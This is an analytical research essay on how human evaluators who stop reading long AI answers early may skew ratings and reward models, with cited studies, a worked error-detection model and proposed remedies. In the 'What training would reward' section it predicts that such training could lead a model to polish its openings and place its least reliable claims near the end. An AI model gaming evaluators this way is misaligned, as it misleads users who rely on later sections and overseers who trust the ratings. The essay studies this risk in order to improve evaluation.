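Evaluators of AI answers may resemble either group. They have to give a verdict, as relevance judges do, but PreferRead's participants had only a short tutorial and could choose an answer after reading very little of it. In 1.9% of trials, they read less than a tenth of the words. De Langis and colleagues excluded those trials from their averages, partly because some participants may have clicked ahead by accident and could not go back.

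## What partial reading does to ratings of long answers

If evaluators leave the later part of a long answer unread, their ratings may reflect its opening more than the rest. The argument has four premises:

1. Evaluators often stop before the end of a long answer.
2. What they have read so far decides when they stop.
3. Text they have not read affects their verdict only through their guesses about it.
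4. The opening of an answer does not fully predict the quality of what comes later.

If all four are true, a fault or merit near the start of an answer changes its rating more than an equally important one near the end.

### How well the premises hold up

The evidence that evaluators stop early comes mainly from short answers. De Langis and colleagues found that people skipped more words towards the end, and the workers in the IFLLM recordings concentrated on the early part. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) offers less precise support, reporting that evaluators relied heavily on skimming and keyword matching. But specialists who are paid hourly and given detailed instructions have less reason to stop, and none of this evidence shows how much of a 1,200-word answer they would read.

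Evaluators may also stop for reasons unrelated to the answer, such as a timer or the end of a shift. Ratings would still overweight openings, because the evaluators would still miss the later text. If the content does determine when they stop, the opening affects both their rating and how much of the rest they read. A strong opening could keep them reading because they expect more useful points, or lead them to stop because they have already settled on a rating.

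An evaluator who stops reading halfway has often glimpsed the rest while scrolling. A table and sensible headings can make an answer look thorough, which may directly affect the rating. But the table would look just as thorough if its figures were wrong. The premise about guesses is therefore more likely to hold for accuracy than for completeness, because headings partly show how complete an answer is.

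The opening of a long answer should be some evidence of the quality of the rest, because one model writes the whole answer on one subject. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write biographies and checked each factual statement automatically against Wikipedia and Google. About 97% of the statements in first sentences were correct, compared with 91% in later ones. A reader who judged the whole biography by its first sentence would therefore expect about three errors per hundred statements, when the later sentences contained about nine.

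Zhao and colleagues also put an error into the first sentence and let the model continue. This did not make the later sentences less accurate. In ordinary biographies, an error slightly raised the chance that the next statement would be wrong, but had no detectable effect on the statements after that.

These results suggest that early errors seldom cause later ones, though they could still predict them. The clustering measure compares each statement with the average for its own biography, so it leaves out differences between biographies. GPT-4o might make more errors throughout a biography when the person is obscure, in which case an evaluator who noticed the early errors would be right to distrust the rest.

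Whether quality declines over a long answer depends partly on the model. Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, had four models summarise long documents and scored how well the source supported each fifth of the summary. With sources of 8,000 tokens (words or parts of words), Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 0.76 in the first fifth to 0.61 in the last. Mistral 7B's scores were much more even, and for some source lengths they were lowest at the start. Both are small models from 2024, so current models may show a different amount of decline.

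### One error in six blocks

Suppose an answer has six blocks of 200 words and contains one serious error. Every evaluator reads the first block and goes on to each further block with probability 0.85. They notice an error in a block they read with probability 0.7. The chance that one evaluator catches an error in block *k* is

*p* = 0.7 × 0.85^(*k*−1)

These invented evaluators are fairly diligent, reading 69% of the answer on average. If three of them work independently and each catches the error with probability *p*, at least two catch it with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³, and at least one catches it with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)³.

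| Block with the error | One evaluator | Majority of three | At least one of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 78% | 97% |
| 2 | 60% | 64% | 93% |
| 3 | 51% | 51% | 88% |
| 4 | 43% | 40% | 81% |
| 5 | 37% | 30% | 74% |
| 6 | 31% | 23% | 67% |

Majority voting widens the gap in the share of errors caught between the first and last blocks from 39 percentage points to 55, because a majority is more reliable than one person when each person is right more than half the time, and less reliable when each is usually wrong. Adding evaluators widens the gap further. A majority vote among nine evaluators would catch 90% of errors in block one and 11% in block six.

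Acting on a report from even one evaluator narrows the gap to 30 points and catches more errors everywhere, but produces more false alarms. If each evaluator wrongly reports a serious error in 10% of sound answers, at least one of three will do so in 27% of them, and a majority in only about 3%.

The figures also hold only if evaluators stop independently. If a dull heading made all three stop at the same place, the chance that at least one would catch an error in block six would fall from 67% to 43%. The chance that a majority would catch it would rise to 35%, because whenever one evaluator reached the error, the other two would have reached it too.

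### What training would reward

To predict what a model would learn from such ratings, suppose evaluators in the same example compare two answers that are identical except that one contains the error. An evaluator who catches the error chooses the sound answer, and one who misses it picks at random. If *p* is the probability of catching the error, the sound answer is chosen with probability (1 + *p*)/2, which is 85% when the error is in block one and 66% when it is in block six. Voting is less harmful here, because even an evaluator who usually misses the error chooses correctly more than half the time. A majority of three would choose the sound answer 94% of the time when the error is in block one and 73% when it is in block six.

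Developers often fit reward models with the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns a difference between two scores into a probability of winning:

P(*A* beats *B*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−(*r*ₐ − *r*ᵦ)))

Here *r*ₐ and *r*ᵦ are the scores of the two answers. To match the individual choices above, the reward model would have to subtract 1.73 points for an error in block one and 0.64 for the same error in block six. A language model trained against those scores would gain 2.7 times as much from removing the early error. Such training should favour strong openings and less care later on. It could also favour answers that leave their least reliable claims until the end, even if the language model has no representation of where evaluators stop.

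The prediction could fail because a reward model processes the whole answer. If it learned from early examples that a wrong dose is a serious fault, it might penalise one anywhere in an answer. Developers can also reward models for passing automatic checks, which don't depend on how much a person reads.

A decline in accuracy towards the end of answers would not confirm the prediction either. Zhao and colleagues attribute the decline they found to the model using up the facts it is most reliable on, which could happen whatever raters rewarded. A fair test would be to train two reward models on the same answers, one with ratings from people who had to read each answer in full and one with ratings from people who could stop reading when they liked.

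### Tests that move the error

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have placed the same error early or late in a long AI answer and shown it to human evaluators. Huang, He and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on machines in *Long-form RewardBench*. They had a model answer 100 prompts at eight lengths, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, then built pairs of answers that differed only in one passage, which was false or harmful in one answer and sound in the other. Varying the passage's position and the answer's length gave 7,200 pairs.

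GPT-4o judged the pairs less accurately when the answers were longer and when the error was in the middle. A Skywork reward model, which outputs a score without writing a judgment, handled longer answers better and was most accurate when the error was near the end. Huang and colleagues suggest that this kind of model learns to focus on the later part of a text because the two texts in a training pair start with the same prompt and differ only after it.

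The Skywork result is some evidence against the prediction about training, since a reward model trained on ratings that gave endings too little weight should have done worst on endings. But the result comes from only one model, and the experiment did not establish how thoroughly anyone had read the examples in its training data.

*Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) tested how well language models find errors in financial documents. The models also had the most trouble finding errors in the middle of three segments, and the least trouble in the last.

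The closest evidence about people is still the code-review experiment by Fregnan and colleagues, in which developers found the discount error less often in the last file than in the first. A similar experiment on AI answers would need to record how far each evaluator read. Otherwise, if an evaluator missed an error in block six, researchers couldn't tell whether the evaluator stopped before reaching it or read it without noticing.

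### When partial reading does little harm

If quality is even throughout an answer, any part of it is a fair sample of the whole. Suppose the blocks in each answer vary at random around its average, with a standard deviation of one point on a ten-point scale. Someone who reads three of the six blocks will estimate the answer's average with a standard error of √(1/3 − 1/6), or about 0.41 points. If two answers differ by a full point on average, this person will choose the better one about 96% of the time. If they differ by a quarter of a point, this falls to 67%. Partial reading would therefore do little harm when one answer is clearly better, and more harm when the answers are close.

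A panel of evaluators doesn't remove this error if they all read the same three blocks, because their sample is still unrepresentative. If three evaluators each read their own random three, at least one of them would read any given block 87.5% of the time.

*LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) tested something similar with summaries of about 200 words. Experienced freelancers checked each clause or short phrase against the source, and the summary's score was the share they judged faithful. Scores based on a random half of these units put the summaries in much the same order as the full scores. The rank correlation was between 0.78 and 0.89, so, ignoring ties, the two sets of scores would put a pair of summaries in the same order roughly 89% to 95% of the time. Estimates were more accurate when each person had a different random half.

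This is good evidence for random samples but weak evidence about people who stop early. The freelancers had judged every unit, and Krishna and colleagues drew the halves from those completed judgments. Each half was also part of the full score it was compared with, so some agreement was inevitable. A random half includes the ending as often as the opening, whereas a reader who stops early misses the ending.

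Krishna and colleagues warned that judging only part of a summary might miss problems when the summary has very few errors. The systems they tested made many errors. When an answer has only one serious error, a random half of its six blocks would leave out that error half the time.

Partial reading may also be harmless if users, like raters, stop after two blocks, because a rating based on those blocks may then predict users' satisfaction better than a rating of the whole answer. This argument is reasonable for a casual question, but much less reasonable for a legal contract or a long report, where someone may rely on a late section months afterwards.

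### Remedies

Asking evaluators questions about the later part of an answer should make them read more of it, since foraging theory predicts that readers stay longer when later paragraphs are worth more to them. Students in Wilkinson and colleagues' study spent more time on the hardest text when they expected difficult questions. If questions raised the chance of going on to the next block from 0.85 to 0.95, one evaluator would catch an error in block six 54% of the time instead of 31%. The chance that a majority would catch it would rise from 23% to 56%, slightly above the single evaluator's chance, because voting helps once each person is more likely than not to catch the error.

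Questions can also provide scent. An evaluator who knows that the question will be about drug interactions can search for the term and ignore everything else. Asking questions after the reading and varying their subject would be safer. In *UniSumEval*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2024) replaced 20% of their evaluators' tasks with checks that had known answers. They used the checks to identify careless evaluators, but did not test whether the checks made anyone read more.

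Asking evaluators for a separate verdict on each section keeps them from abandoning the answer after the second block. They can still skim within a section, but they read at least its opening. In the example, evaluators who read every block would catch the error 70% of the time wherever it was. When evaluators in Krishna and colleagues' study judged summaries unit by unit instead of giving one overall rating, the average standard deviation between their scores fell from 14.0 to 7.8 on a 100-point scale. Part of this drop is due to arithmetic, since an average of many small judgments varies less than a single overall rating.

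In another test, people judged altered and unaltered units with 93% accuracy, taking a median of 41 seconds per unit, including time spent consulting a long source. If a 1,200-word answer had 100 such units, checking them all would take over an hour, compared with five minutes for an ordinary reading. People who judge units separately can also miss a contradiction between two sections that each look fine alone.

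Random starting points would spread attention more evenly without requiring more reading. Suppose each evaluator starts at a random block and returns to the beginning after the last block. With the same chance of stopping, one evaluator would catch the error 48% of the time, wherever it was. The chance that a majority catches it would rise from 23% to 48% for an error in block six, but fall from 78% to 48% for an error in block one. Overall, the method hardly reduces missed errors. It also suits some answers badly, such as proofs, where a reader who starts in the middle gains very little until they go back. *LongEval* sampled separate units, so its results don't show how well people judge an answer when they start in the middle.

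Giving evaluators a summary saves time but may encourage them to stop reading sooner. In *Language models can self-lengthen to generate long texts*, Quan, Tang and colleagues (2024) had people rate answers of 2,000 to 8,000 words with the help of summaries and analyses from GPT-4o. Outlines led Reader and Payne's students to sample several texts before choosing one, so a summary could help an evaluator decide where to look. But if the summary leaves out an error, every evaluator who relies on it will miss that error. Quan and colleagues do not report how the summaries affected the ratings.

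Automatic fact-checkers usually count every claim equally, so one crucial error among thirty correct details can have little effect on the score. Weighting claims by importance addresses this weakness. Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, had a model falsify the most important claim in answers to 6,733 questions. For questions with a single correct answer, this lowered a standard accuracy score from 83% to 77% and a score that counted only vital claims from 73% to 49%.

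A stricter version flagged any answer with at least one unsupported vital claim. It flagged 90% of the falsified answers but also 45% of the originals, some of which may have contained real errors. For questions with many acceptable answers, such as a request for a biography, it flagged 74% of the falsified answers and 53% of the originals. A flag is therefore a reason to check an answer more closely, but not enough to reject it.

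The falsified claims also tended to come near the start, where human evaluators are most likely to read them. Wanner and colleagues showed that a scorer that processes the whole answer can give a crucial early error too little weight. People who stop reading early may give it too much. A list of vital claims could still help them by pointing to an important passage near the end, if whoever makes the list has read that far.

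Two later papers extend the idea. *Beyond Precision* (2026) measures whether answers include the most important facts. *Judge Like Human Examiners* (2026) gives partial credit on weighted scoring points, but much of the wrong information falls into its half-credit category, which would be too lenient for an answer that states a dangerous dose.

Giving evaluators a model's scores to start from goes furthest towards covering the whole text. Lee and colleagues showed evaluators a model's verdict on each sentence of a summary, with its reasons. Agreement between evaluators rose from 0.28 to 0.63 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They still rejected 19% of the errors the model had flagged and found errors in 2.6% of the sentences it had not flagged. The rise in agreement doesn't show that their verdicts became more accurate, because people who defer to the same model will also agree more.

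Foraging theory suggests that a model's flags could lead evaluators to miss the errors the model misses. A flag has a strong scent and can draw an evaluator to an error in the last block, but it also makes unflagged passages look less worth reading. If the model overlooks errors in the middle, as GPT-4o did in Huang and colleagues' test, evaluators who read the opening and then follow the flags will tend to miss those errors too. Asking evaluators to check a random selection of unflagged passages would show how often this happens.

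In *Overview of the NTCIR-19 Automatic Evaluation of LLMs 2 (AEOLLM-2) Task*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe scores for 640 research reports with a median length of about 9,610 tokens. A model first scored comprehensiveness, insight and instruction following, and people revised its scores where necessary. People scored readability unaided. Competing automatic methods then tried to reproduce the final scores. The best rank correlations were 0.69 for comprehensiveness and insight, 0.54 for instruction following and 0.52 for readability. Readability may be harder for machines to judge, but some of the closer agreement on the other three qualities could have arisen because their scores began as machine scores. Chen and colleagues report no comparison with people who scored those qualities unaided.

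### What researchers report doing

In *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (June 2026), Mei, Hsu and colleagues surveyed human evaluation in research on long generated texts. They read 284 papers from major language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025 and recorded whether each gave any information on 20 aspects of its method. They expected most studies to report 15 or 16 of these, but the median was 7.

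Only about half of the papers included the guidelines given to evaluators. About 22% described how they ensured the quality of the judgments, and 6% described filtering out poor data. These figures may undercount the precautions taken, since researchers may not have mentioned all of them.

Three was the most common number of evaluators among papers that reported how many they used. About 30% of papers explained how they resolved disagreements, and 38% of those used majority voting, the most common method. The panel in the six-block example is therefore a familiar arrangement, although many of these studies asked evaluators for preferences or scores rather than reports of errors.

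Mei and colleagues also used language models to screen about 8,400 papers that a keyword search had selected. By their counts, the share of papers on long texts that used human evaluation fell from about 61% in 2023 to 43% in 2025. The shares are approximate because 72 of the 356 papers selected for manual review did not meet the criteria. Researchers increasingly use human judgments to check automatic judges. If the people stopped reading early, an automatic judge could score worse for finding an error they never reached.
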